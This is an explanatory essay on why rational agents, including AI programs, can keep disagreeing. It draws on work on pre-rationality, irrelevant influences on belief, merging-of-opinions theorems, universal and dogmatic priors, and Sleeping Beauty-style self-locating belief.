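The actual 0.6 program has a prior but no pre-prior, so *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* asks why it should care about a condition that mentions one. Demski considers two interpretations of a pre-prior. It might be something an outside theorist adds to state the condition, but then it is unclear why the agent should satisfy that condition. Or it might describe the agent's actual beliefs about how things would have gone if the agent had been different. This is less objectionable, but reasoning about such alternatives has its own problems, and Demski doubts that it is the right way to make the idea precise.

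He compares the AI to a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. An engineer could program the robot to look for signs of damage and repair itself. If the robot learned that a ray had hit a certain memory cell, it would stop trusting the number in that cell. This looks very much like updating to become pre-rational. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* has a similar example, in which someone learns that a probe in their brain randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago. They would probably want to reverse the change.

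Both examples are easier than the case of the programmer's coin, because the robot and the person had earlier beliefs to return to, and the engineer gave the robot a rule for doing so. The AI had no belief before its 0.6. If the programmer had told it to disregard any number chosen by a coin, it would still need to know what to use instead.

Dai complained that theorists spend much more effort on defining rationality than on explaining how to become rational. Hanson replied that the problem was too hard to solve all at once, but that one could make progress by slowly collecting constraints on what counts as rational. He thought pre-rationality might be one of them. Demski thought Hanson had misdescribed the complaint, since Dai had asked for advice to one particular AI that already obeys all the usual rules of probability and choice, not for a method that works from any starting point.

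Demski compares Hanson's paper to John Nash's original proposal of an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. It would have been unfair to demand that Nash also explain how players get there. But game theorists later found that players often have great difficulty reaching a Nash equilibrium and reach correlated equilibria more easily, which suggests that Nash's assumptions are too strong. If nobody can explain how an agent could become pre-rational, that will also count against the condition. The pact partly explains this for the mirror-image programs, but it relies on their interest in the total penalty and gives neither program evidence about A.

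### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Philosophers have had much the same debate about ordinary beliefs. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) describes Fred, whose parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood. Fred realises that if they had settled in the conservative one, he would have had very different political views on essentially the same evidence.

The best-known real example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic ones. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to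 Oxford.

A cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. In an example from *You just believe that because* (White 2010), remembering that a friend's baby is named Owen both causes and supports the belief that the baby is a boy. But going to Oxford does not support the analytic–synthetic distinction, and coin B does not support 0.6.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) reports White's view that such causes are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that equally good philosophers reject the distinction, or would if they existed. Vavova replies that people can have reason to distrust a belief even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, learning this would still be disturbing. She treats both disagreement and irrelevant causes as possible evidence of error.

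The coin toss does seem to make the two programs' disagreement harder to justify. If Ann's program knew only that Bob's gives heads a probability of 0.4, it could suppose that its own programmer had been more careful. Once it learns that a coin toss determined both numbers, it can no longer justify the disagreement that way.

Vavova's own principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that they must set aside the belief and the arguments for it. She illustrates this with an experiment in which half the participants watch a video with hidden messages that make them interpret data in a particular way. Everyone then reads the same data on pet therapy for ill elderly patients. One participant becomes convinced that pet therapy works, then learns about the messages but not whether she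 was shown them. She can't argue that she wasn't shown them because pet therapy does work, since that relies on the belief in doubt. There is a 50 percent chance that she misread the data, so she should become less confident.

By the same reasoning, the AI can't defend its 0.6 by saying that A probably will land heads and that it was lucky that B did too. But the participant who sets aside her reading of the data still has the data, and could ask someone who did not see the video to interpret them, while the AI has no data left to interpret once it sets aside its prior. Vavova says that her principle does not generally tell people how far to revise, or even in which direction, and that they sometimes can't correct an influence at all. The AI may be in that position, since it has good reason to distrust 0.6 but no reason yet to prefer 0.5.

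Miriam Schoenfield describes a related problem in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*. A pilot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She reads her instruments, works out what they imply, and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has been short of oxygen, and that such pilots do no better than chance at interpreting these readings. It seems obvious that she should go back to 50 percent. But before take-off, an ideal version of her would already have known what each reading implied, and would have thought the state of her brain irrelevant to how much fuel she had. By that prior, the most accurate policy is to ignore ground control. The 0.6 program reached the same result when it calculated an expected inaccuracy of 0.24 for staying and 0.25 for moving.

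One solution is for the pilot to treat her own reasoning as another instrument. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a wall is red, sees it as red, and then learns that their colour vision is no better than chance. They should return to 80 percent, and the pilot would return to 50 percent in the same way. Schoenfield argues that this can't work consistently if the pilot is unsure what it is rational to believe, and she sketches an alternative that separates a person's immediate opinions from those they would reach on reflection. Even if the instrument approach works, it takes people back to the probability they had before using the faulty instrument, and the AI has no earlier probability to return to because its faulty instrument is the prior itself.

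### Agents with training records

A person can only guess which of their attitudes come from a gene or from a parent's example, but an AI's developers can record its training data, its training settings, and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Two AI agents that exchanged these records could use them as the background information K in Hanson's equation and check claims that the astronomers could only argue about.

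Suppose Ann's program and Bob's give different probabilities to some event and, according to the records, learned from different data. Each program can then update on the other's data. Or suppose Ann's developer tried ten settings and kept the one that had forecast past events best. Her program's prior then tracks the truth to some extent, so the program has a reason to trust its own prior more. But the test results are also evidence, and Bob's program can use them once it sees them.

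The programmer's coin is more like a third case, in which a developer trains both programs with the same code on the same data but with different seeds. If the programs disagree, the records show that only the seeds caused the disagreement. Swapping the seeds would have swapped the programs, and a seed is no more likely to favour heads when a coin is about to land heads. Unless a program doubts the records, it can't believe that its own prior had a special origin. By Hanson's corollary, the programs can't both be pre-rational and keep different probabilities.

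Records might also help the two programs decide what probability to adopt instead. The developer could repeat the training with a hundred other seeds and see what probability each resulting program gives. The average would be a rough counterpart to Hanson's average for the species, and both programs could adopt it without either deferring to the other. Averaging would remove the effect of the seeds but not any error in the code or data that the programs share. Repeating the training would be very expensive for a large model.

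The argument for a common prior is harder to apply to agents from different developers. Suppose Ann's developer always sets the prior for a coin to 0.6 and Bob's always sets it to 0.4, and neither developer has ever tossed a coin to decide. Each program can reason that it could not have had a different prior. The equation then doesn't cover other priors, so both programs can be pre-rational while they disagree. Vavova mentions a similar difficulty about people, some of whom would not have existed without the factor that influenced their beliefs. One could answer that Ann might have hired Bob's developer, and that the programs should treat that choice as the coin toss. But they couldn't determine from a training record whether they should go back that far.

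## Two learners who watch the same data

Ann and Bob have told each other everything, but Ann still gives the bent coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on the next toss, and Bob gives it 5/7. Further discussion would not bring these probabilities closer, but they can keep tossing the coin. If they watch another 100 tosses together and 50 land heads, Ann's probability stays at 0.500 and Bob's drops to 0.514. The gap between them shrinks from 21 percentage points to about 1.

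How fast the gap closes depends on the question. After n further tosses, half of them heads, the gap for the next toss is 3 / (2(n + 7)), so a hundred times as many tosses make it about a hundred times smaller. Ann and Bob could also ask whether heads will be in the majority in the long run. Ann answers 1/2 to both questions throughout, while Bob's answers change as follows:

| Further tosses, half of them heads | Bob: next toss lands heads | Bob: heads in the majority in the long run |
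|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 0.514 | 0.615 |
| 10,000 | 0.50015 | 0.512 |

On the second question, the gap becomes only about ten times smaller between 100 tosses and 10,000. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* finds the same two rates for a sceptic who starts at 1/9 and an optimist who starts at 8/9. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time, their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by about 0.01, but their probabilities for some event involving future tosses still differ by 0.23.

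### The merging theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob watch the same endless series of observations, and Bob gives a positive probability to every event that Ann does. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that Ann is then certain their probabilities will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the two probabilities they give any future event will shrink to zero. If Ann also gives a positive probability to every event that Bob does, Bob is certain of this too.

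The proof uses the probability Bob gave to all the data so far, divided by the probability Ann gave to the same data. Each toss multiplies this ratio by Bob's probability for the result divided by Ann's. Under the theorem's condition, the ratio converges to a positive number. For the bent coin, the limit is 4f³, where f is the long-run share of heads. If half the tosses land heads, the limit is 0.5, and after the 102 tosses Ann and Bob have seen, the ratio is already 0.51. Once later tosses can hardly change the ratio, the two agents must be giving those tosses nearly the same probabilities.

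If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and another is certain that it is 75 percent, no number of tosses will change either agent's mind. Agents can also fail to merge even though their forecasts for the next observation get closer. QuantEcon compares an agent who thinks that each measurement in a series averages 0 with one who thinks that the m-th averages 2/√m. Both expect the same random scatter, and neither rules out any finite set of measurements. Their forecasts for the next measurement converge, but the agents never merge, because there is always some event in the infinite future that one thinks certain and the other impossible. If the second agent expected averages of 2/m instead, they would merge.

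*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Convergence therefore requires some agreement between the priors from the start, though much less than a common prior.

The theorem also describes only what the agents expect. It doesn't cover a coin that lands heads exactly 65 percent of the time, because Ann and Bob both spread their probability over a continuous range and so gave that exact number zero probability. They still converge in that case, by a different theorem about simple models of this kind. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a version that doesn't rely on anybody's beliefs. If two forecasters' predictions don't converge, a gambler can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against the forecasts. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, and one forecaster keeps putting the chance of heads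 at 30 percent while the other puts it at 75 percent. A gambler who bets at the first forecaster's odds, and splits the stake between heads and tails according to the second's probabilities, multiplies it by about 5.6 every four tosses.

### Universal priors in two languages

Ann and Bob's priors for the coin assume that one toss doesn't affect the next. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a "universal" prior that assumes far less. It covers every computer program that could be making the predictions and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so different languages give different universal priors. Solomonoff's approach therefore doesn't supply a single correct prior any more than rules like indifference did.

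Suppose Ann's and Bob's predictors use different programming languages. Suppose also that an interpreter for Bob's language, which is a program that runs programs written in it, takes 1,000 bits to write in Ann's. Every program of L bits in Bob's language then has a counterpart of L + 1,000 bits in Ann's. So Ann's prior gives any data at least 2^−1000 times the probability that Bob's does, apart from a fixed factor that makes the weights add up to one. An interpreter for Ann's language gives a similar bound in the other direction. Each predictor therefore gives positive probability to any data that the other does, and their predictions will merge.

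This fraction also limits how much they can disagree in total. Suppose the data are 0s and 1s. Bob's probability for the data so far is never more than 2^1000 times Ann's, so the natural logarithm of the ratio is never more than 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. Bob expects each new digit to increase this logarithm by at least twice the square of the gap between their predictions. So the squares of all the gaps, over the whole future, have an expected total of at most

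1,000 × (ln 2) / 2 ≈ 347.

A gap of 10 points adds 0.01 to this total, so Bob expects at most about 35,000 gaps of that size or larger, however long the two predictors run. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a similar guarantee that, when data follow a fixed program, changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

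But the constant can be large. Suppose Bob's language has a short command that prints one particular string of 1,000 patternless binary digits, and Ann's does not. If the data follow this string, Bob will soon predict each digit with near certainty, while Ann will keep giving each one a probability of about 1/2 until the string ends. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, and interpreters can be much longer.

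A natural choice of language would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for the long-run share of time each machine would come up. Leike and Hutter report that no stable set of shares exists. One could instead allow only languages with short interpreters to and from a reference language, but someone would still have to choose that reference language.

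### Priors that never converge

If the data come from a process that a program can describe, a universal prior gives that process some weight from the start, and its predictions approach the truth. Other priors that seem to rule nothing out may not lead to the truth. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, studied samples from an unknown distribution over the whole numbers. Beliefs converge to the true distribution under one family of priors, but they may not if such a prior is mixed with a lump of probability on a single distribution.

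Failures of this kind also occur in ordinary problems. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) examines how to estimate a location, such as the true length of a rod, when the measurement errors follow an unknown distribution. Even a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, can lead to estimates that never settle on the right answer.

The problem arises because there are infinitely many possible values. Two distributions can nearly agree about the common values and still differ enormously about the rare ones. Rare values keep turning up in a long sample, and they can determine which hypothesis looks best. An agent can therefore give weight to distributions arbitrarily close to the true one and still make very different predictions from someone who knows the truth. This doesn't contradict the merging theorem, because the agent gave the true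 distribution itself a probability of zero. Such an agent is also certain beforehand that its beliefs will converge to the truth, so it would not expect the failure.

### Agreeing on the data but not on what they mean

Merging concerns future observations, but people often use observations to learn about something else. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that two agents can come to agree completely about the observations and still disagree about what they are using them to learn.

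Suppose Ann and Bob want to know whether a large batch of steel is good. Ann's prior is 1/3 and Bob's is 2/3. They test sample after sample with a meter that reads "high" or "low". Ann is 99.9 percent sure that the meter is right 70 percent of the time, give or take 0.2 points. Bob is equally sure that the figure is 71 percent, with the same margin. Each allows a 0.1 percent chance that the readings have nothing to do with the quality of the steel. After an unlimited number of tests, their probabilities that the steel is good depend on the share of high readings:

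| Long-run share of high readings | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.70 | nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| About 0.71 | 1/3 | nearly 1 |
| About 0.30 | nearly 0 | 2/3 |
| About 0.29 | 1/3 | nearly 0 |
| Anything else | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the share is 0.70, Ann concludes that the steel is good. Bob expected 0.71 or 0.29, so he concludes that the meter is uninformative and goes back to his prior. Whatever the share is, their probabilities that the steel is good end up at least 1/3 apart, although both now expect the same share of high readings in future. In this model they know all about each other's priors, so each is almost certain from the start that they themselves will learn the truth and the other won't.

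They may agree for a long time before they disagree. After 10,000 tests with 70 percent high readings, Bob can't yet tell 0.70 from 0.71 with any confidence, and both are nearly certain that the steel is good. After a million tests he can tell the difference, and his probability that the steel is good is back at 2/3. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such long spells of agreement occur whenever the agents' doubts about the signals are small enough.

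More high readings could make Bob less confident. For example, traces of radioactive material at three sites would strongly suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building in the country would suggest a faulty detector. Whether small doubts cause lasting disagreement depends on how quickly the probability of unexpected frequencies falls off. In Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, agreement survives if the probability falls off as fast as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution.

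### Agents that choose their own evidence

So far the agents have only watched. An agent that acts also affects what it sees, and its prior may keep it from ever making the observations that would correct it. Leike and Hutter studied this in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that uses a universal prior and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any routine that a program can carry out. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but never pays any reward again once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent obeys, this world produces the same observations as an ordinary one, so no evidence can count against it. If the prior gives this world 99 percent, the agent expects less than 1 percent of the maximum reward from any departure,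 and it sticks to the routine as long as it expects more than that from following it. The routine might be to predict binary digits in a way that gets only one in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The language behind such a prior can be close to an ordinary one. In this case it can run any ordinary program with only 7 extra bits. An interpreter that short guarantees that the agent will soon predict about as well as an ordinary agent, but not that it will act as well, because it learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes.

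Two such agents with different routines would learn different things. If Ann's agent fears the left-hand door and Bob's fears the right, each could show the other that the door it fears is safe, which neither would learn alone. But Ann's agent might believe that the left-hand door is dangerous only for itself, and then Bob's records would not change that belief.

An agent could instead explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that does so and eventually performs well, on average over time, in every computable world, whatever language it started with. This requires taking actions that it thinks are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

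### Agents that predict each other

Another difficulty arises when the data include the other agent's behaviour. A universal predictor considers only processes that a program can carry out, but no program can fully carry out ideal universal prediction. If Ann and Bob are both ideal predictors, each may therefore give the other's actual behaviour a probability of zero, in which case the merging theorem does not apply. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others use. Several results from the 1990s and 2000s suggested that finding such a class was hard or impossible.

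*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general solution. Every player can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given program is more likely than not to output heads. A program could query the oracle about itself and then output the opposite of the answer, which would make any fixed answer wrong. In such cases the oracle answers at random, so the program outputs heads half the time and neither answer is wrong. The strategies that players can compute with the oracle include all ordinary computable ones, as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about this whole class of strategies.

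In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players of this kind eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. If the players don't know the game, they can still learn to respond almost optimally to each other by exploring with Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. A computer can approximate the required oracle and strategies as closely as one likes, but it can't calculate how close its approximation is at any point.

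These players can have different priors over strategies, but they must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit this is hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two transparent AI agents could agree to use the same approximation of the oracle, which seems easier than agreeing on a prior. But the approximation would be another thing they had to share before the evidence arrived. Learning to play well against each other also wouldn't make them agree about questions the game never tests.

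### When the agents have to decide

Ann and Bob can work out how many more tosses they need to see before their probabilities of heads on the next toss are close. If half the tosses keep landing heads, their probabilities will be within one percentage point of each other after 144 more tosses. A decision that depends on a smaller difference needs more tosses, and waiting for them may not be worthwhile.

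For a yes-or-no question, shared evidence removes less disagreement than it seems to. In the valve example, Ann started at odds of 1:1 on a leak and Bob at 1:4. Each warning doubles the odds for both, so Ann's stay four times Bob's. After ten independent tests that all give warnings, her odds are 1,024:1 and his are 256:1. Both are now more than 99 percent sure of a leak, which is close enough for most purposes. But if replacing a sound valve costs 500 times as much as leaving a leaking one in place, Ann should replace it and Bob should not.

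Many decisions concern events that happen only once, such as the first launch of a new rocket or the effect of a new policy in one country. Earlier launches and other countries provide evidence, but agents with different priors may disagree about how similar those cases are. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that economists who assess a policy care about what that policy will do, not how often future studies will report a particular result. The outcome arrives after the decision and may fit both priors fairly well.

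Shared evidence therefore works best at resolving disagreements about things the agents can observe repeatedly, provided neither has ruled out what the other expects. It may never resolve disagreements about hidden causes, untried actions or the reliability of the evidence itself. Even where it would eventually bring two agents to agree, they may still disagree when they have to act.

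## A sleeper and a visitor who disagree about a coin

Most of Ann and Bob's disagreements so far have come from different priors. In the next case they share a prior and tell each other everything they can, but they may still disagree because Ann is unsure about her place in time.

On Sunday, an experimenter puts Ann to sleep and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter picks Monday or Tuesday at random and wakes her only on that day. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her on both days and erases her memory of the first waking before the second. The experimenter also picks one of the two days at random for Bob to visit, without telling him which. Ann and Bob know these rules. Bob arrives and finds Ann awake. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

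In 100 such experiments, Bob expects 50 heads and 50 tails. He finds Ann awake all 50 times after tails but only 25 times after heads, because in the other 25 he comes on a day when she is asleep. So 25 of the 75 meetings follow heads, and when he finds her awake, his probability of heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

Philosophers disagree about what Ann should answer. They call beliefs such as "today is Monday" and "I am Ann" self-locating because their truth depends on when they are held or who holds them, unlike "the coin landed heads." Halfers argue that Ann knew on Sunday that she would wake up without knowing the day, so she has learned nothing unexpected and her probability of heads should still be 1/2. Thirders argue that it should be 1/3, because 100 experiments contain on average 150 wakings, of which only 50 follow heads.

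Bob's arrival doesn't change Ann's probability for heads, whether she is a thirder or a halfer, because he had a 50 percent chance of coming today whatever the day and however the coin landed. A thirder Ann therefore agrees with Bob, while a halfer Ann stays at 1/2, even though she can check his calculation and find no mistake. On Sunday they gave the same probability to every possible sequence of wakings and visits, and now neither has any information left to share.

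The case is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original problem, the single waking after heads always happens on Monday. Adam Elga defended 1/3 as the sleeper's probability for heads on waking in 2000, and David Lewis defended 1/2 a year later.

### Disagreement as a reason to give up 1/2

One response is that a rule must be wrong if it produces such disagreements. In *Agreement on anthropics*, the blogger Katja Grace imagines a wedding in a Chinese town with poor census data and too few women. The husband is surprised to be a husband, and concludes that the shortage is probably smaller than he thought. His wife expected to have a husband who would reason this way, so she learns nothing from having one. They disagree about the town, although each thinks the other reasoned well.

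The couple follow the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists in some reference class. The husband's class is men and the wife's is women. Under the rival self-indication assumption, people give more weight to worlds that contain more people in their situation. If the couple followed that assumption instead, both would weight each possible town by its number of couples, and they would agree. If Ann is a thirder, she and Bob agree for the same reason, since both in effect count meetings.

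If Ann is a halfer, she also loses money to Bob. Suppose he offers her a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. She values it at 0.50 and he values it at 0.33, so both want the trade. Over the 75 meetings, she pays 30 and collects 25. In the original problem, halfers can blame such losses on a bookmaker who sells Ann two losing tickets after tails but only one winning ticket after heads. That explanation doesn't work here, because Bob comes only once. On Sunday, Ann would have predicted the loss and decided to refuse the ticket.

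Others attack the claim that Ann learns nothing by waking up. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) uses an outsider called Prince Probability who, like Bob, may or may not meet the sleeper. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that the sleeper dreams, and that her probability of heads while dreaming is 1/2. When the experimenter wakes her, she learns that today is a day on which she wakes, and her probability has to fall below 1/2. With two further assumptions about what she believes while dreaming, it falls to exactly 1/3. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) uses Aumann's theorem against the halfers, and concludes that 1/2 is the right answer for the experimenters but not for a sleeper who has lost her memory and doesn't know the day.

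### Accepting the disagreement

In *When Beauties Disagree* (2015), John Pittard draws the opposite lesson from a case of this kind. He argues that halfers should keep their answer and accept that rationality is "robustly perspectival". What a person ought to believe can then depend on the position they see the evidence from, even after they have shared everything they can put into words. On this view, Ann and Bob are both rational.

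The forum post *Sleeping Beauty* defends a similar conclusion with clones instead of memory loss. After tails, the experimenter makes an exact copy of the sleeping participant and puts it in a second room. A friend enters one of the two rooms at random and finds someone there. The friend says the probability of heads is 1/3, and a halfer participant says it is 1/2. If the friend repeats this with new participants, a third of the meetings will follow heads. But a participant who repeats the experiment every night and hears the result each day will count heads about half the time, and will meet the friend about as often after heads as after tails. Each person's probability therefore matches a frequency that they would observe.

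This defence depends on how we count. Suppose every copy keeps a diary and keeps taking part. About half of the entries record heads if we follow a single person through each copying, but only about a third do if we combine all the diaries, because each tails adds another diarist. A thirder will say that Ann should not ignore the other diaries, since any of them might be hers.

The halfer's position also becomes harder to defend if the experimenter tells Ann and Bob that it is Monday. Bob still gives heads a probability of 1/3, because Ann was certain to be awake on Monday after tails but had only a 50 percent chance after heads. If Ann is a halfer who follows Lewis, she divides the probability of heads evenly between the two days, and does the same with tails. Learning that it is Monday therefore leaves her probability of heads at 1/2, so she and Bob still disagree even though both know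 what day it is.

Some halfers can avoid disagreeing with Bob. Under the "Halfer Rule", which *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2016) criticises, Ann rules out every course of events that contains no waking like her present one, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. When she sees Bob, she rules out the cases in which the coin landed heads and he came on the day she slept through. Her probability of heads falls to 1/3, the same as his. But if Bob isn't there, she rules out the cases in which the coin landed heads and he came on her only waking day, and again she gets 1/3. So before she opens her eyes she says 1/2, even though she knows she will say 1/3 whatever she sees.

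The example in the 2016 paper has the same structure. The sleeper wakes on both days and sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday, without knowing which coin she is looking at. If she sees heads, she can rule out that both coins landed tails. That leaves three equally likely pairs of results, and the coins match in only one of them, so she gives a match a probability of 1/3. She also gives it 1/3 if she sees tails. Yet she knew on Sunday that two fair coins match half the time.

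### The bookie and the group

The debate over whether probabilities can depend on who is asking predates Ann and Bob's case. Leslie (1997) argued in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* that they can. In his example, someone divides 100 women at random into groups of 95 and 5, then tosses a coin to decide which is called the Heads group. An outsider assigns a probability of 1/2 to the Heads group being larger, but every woman assigns a probability of 95 percent to her own group being larger.

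Bostrom (1999), in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, replied that these are answers to different questions. Suppose Chris is in the Heads group but doesn't know it. She gives 95 percent to "my group is larger" but, like the outsider, only 50 percent to "the Heads group is larger". If they both learn that Chris is in the Heads group, and both regard her as a random pick from the 100 women, they both raise their probability that the Heads group is larger to 95 percent.

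Bostrom then gave an example in which people do disagree about the same question. An automatic device tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. It creates a group of ten people if the coin lands heads and of one person if it lands tails. There is also one other person, the bookie, who exists in either case. Everybody knows these facts and knows whether they are the bookie. By the self-sampling assumption, a person had a 1/11 chance of being the bookie after heads and a 1/2 chance after tails. The bookie's probability of heads is therefore

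(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/2) = 2/13,

or about 15 percent. For a member of the group, it is

(10/11) / (10/11 + 1/2) = 20/31,

or about 65 percent. Bostrom did not find this paradoxical. The bookie knows "I am the bookie" and the others know "I am in the group", so their information differs, although only in such first-person facts. He saw no reason to be surprised that first-person facts can bear on other facts.

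He also showed that these people will not bet. Suppose the bookie bets with the whole group, receiving 0.55 from each member after heads and paying each 1 after tails. A member of the group expects to break even. So does the bookie, who thinks heads unlikely but would collect from ten people after heads and pay only one after tails. If the bookie bets with only one member, being chosen is evidence for tails, because a member is more likely to be chosen from a group of one than from a group of ten. The chosen member's probability of heads drops to 2/13, the same as the bookie's.

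Ann and Bob did want to bet, because she treated herself as a random pick from her own wakings only, while the bookie and the group use one reference class for everybody. If Ann and Bob both treated themselves as random picks from her wakings and his visit together, they would agree on 3/7. But Bob seems to face an ordinary question about a coin and a bed that might have been empty, and it's odd that his answer depends on whom he counts as his peers. Bostrom's numbers also depend on who is counted. If ten more people exist who have nothing to do with the coin, the bookie's probability of heads rises to 36 percent and the group's to 85 percent.

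### A visitor who disagrees with thirders

Thirders can't use the need for agreement against halfers without some risk to themselves. Caie, in *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, describes Esme, who goes to sleep in a red room. If a fair coin lands heads, she wakes there alone. If it lands tails, an exact duplicate of her wakes at the same time in a blue room. Each person who wakes first lies with closed eyes, then opens them and sees the colour of the room. Adam sits awake in a third room throughout, knows the rules, and learns nothing about the coin. Their probabilities of heads are as follows:

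| | While Esme's eyes are closed | After she sees the red room |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Esme as a thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Esme as a halfer like Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Esme as a "double halfer" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the double halfer, who stays at 1/2 throughout, always agrees with Adam. Thirders agreed with Bob because he met one waking at a time and might have met none. Adam is always there, and he faces either one Esme or two.

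Caie thinks it very plausible that at least one rational way of updating guarantees that people who have exchanged all their information will agree about the coin. If so, the case counts against both thirders and Lewis's kind of halfer. A thirder could object that Esme and Adam have not exchanged everything. While her eyes are closed, she knows that Adam knows what Esme believes. But she might be the duplicate, and Adam isn't sure that there is a duplicate, so she doesn't know that he knows what *she* believes.

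Caie answers by giving them earphones, through which a computer relays Adam's words to whoever is awake in the coloured rooms. Exact duplicates always give the same reply, so the computer can pass it on to Adam in a single voice. They can talk until neither has anything new to tell the other, and Caie would find it surprising if they had still failed to share their evidence about the coin. The thirder's objection wouldn't help Lewis's halfer anyway, since she disagrees with Adam after she has found out who she is.

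Caie also describes, without endorsing it, a way to defend the disagreement. Suppose people should choose the probability with the lowest squared error, averaged equally over everyone who could be in their state of knowledge. With her eyes closed, Esme could be one person after heads or either of two after tails, so her best answer is 1/3. Adam could be one person after heads or one after tails, so his is 1/2. They disagree because they apply the same standard to different sets of people.

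### What Ann cannot pass on

Most first-person information is easy to share. If Ann says "I have blue eyes", Bob learns that the woman in front of him has blue eyes. But if she says "I am this one", he learns nothing. *Sleeping Beauty* points out that a participant can keep telling her friend "It's me", but a copy would say the same thing and be equally right. Bob can pick out the same waking as Ann by calling it the one he is visiting. But he might have found the bed empty, while Ann, if she is a halfer, thinks she could never have found herself asleep. She can explain this to him, but the explanation gives him no evidence about the coin.

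Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to Ann as a halfer describes her. His states are meant to be complete descriptions, but "today is Monday" is neither true nor false of a state that includes both days. Suppose the coin lands tails and Bob comes on Monday. In that one state, Ann wakes once with Bob and once without him, so the state belongs to two of her cells. The proof fails because the cells overlap, as it did for Clarisse and her rectangles.

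One can repair the framework by making each state a combination of a possible world and a person at a time. Ann's cells then no longer overlap, but none of them can be identical to any of Bob's, because hers contain only states centred on her and his only states centred on him. Pooling evidence therefore can't put them in the same cell. Caie proves that only some priors over these finer states guarantee agreement about the coin. If the agents had no self-locating beliefs, any common prior would guarantee agreement.

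The coin's fairness doesn't settle which of these priors to use, because it doesn't determine how to divide the probability of tails between two wakings. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that no such division is rationally compelling. Part of her argument draws on Bertrand's paradox, the older puzzle behind the cube factory. In practice, she says, purely self-locating probabilities only express what a person is trying to achieve. Ann, for example, might want to be right at as many wakings as possible, or in as many experiments as possible. This resembles Dai's view that a prior partly measures what one cares about.

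Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, offers another reason why people with the same present evidence might differ. He argues that when someone's evidence about their place in the world gets worse, they should keep the beliefs that their earlier, better evidence supported. On Sunday, Ann knew what day it was and gave heads 1/2, so she might be entitled to stay at 1/2 even if her evidence on waking supports 1/3. Ackermans argues that this type of defence fails.

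### Programs that wake up without a memory

A machine's memory can be erased this precisely, unlike a person's. *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024) describes a robot built for the experiment, called a shabti. Its program is stored in permanent memory, and it can't function until someone inserts a blank memory unit. At the end of the day, a switch makes that unit read-only. A shabti that wakes with a fresh unit has the same program as before and no record of the previous day.

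Software that an operator can copy or restart could be in the same position. Suppose a test is equally likely to succeed or fail. An operator runs Ann's program on one of two servers, chosen at random, if the test succeeds, and on both if it fails. Bob's program contacts one of the servers at random and gets a reply, so it should now assign success a probability of 1/3. If Ann's program is a halfer, it will assign 1/2. The two programs can read each other's code, but nothing in it would change either probability. The operator's log of how many copies are running would reveal whether the test succeeded, but neither program has it.

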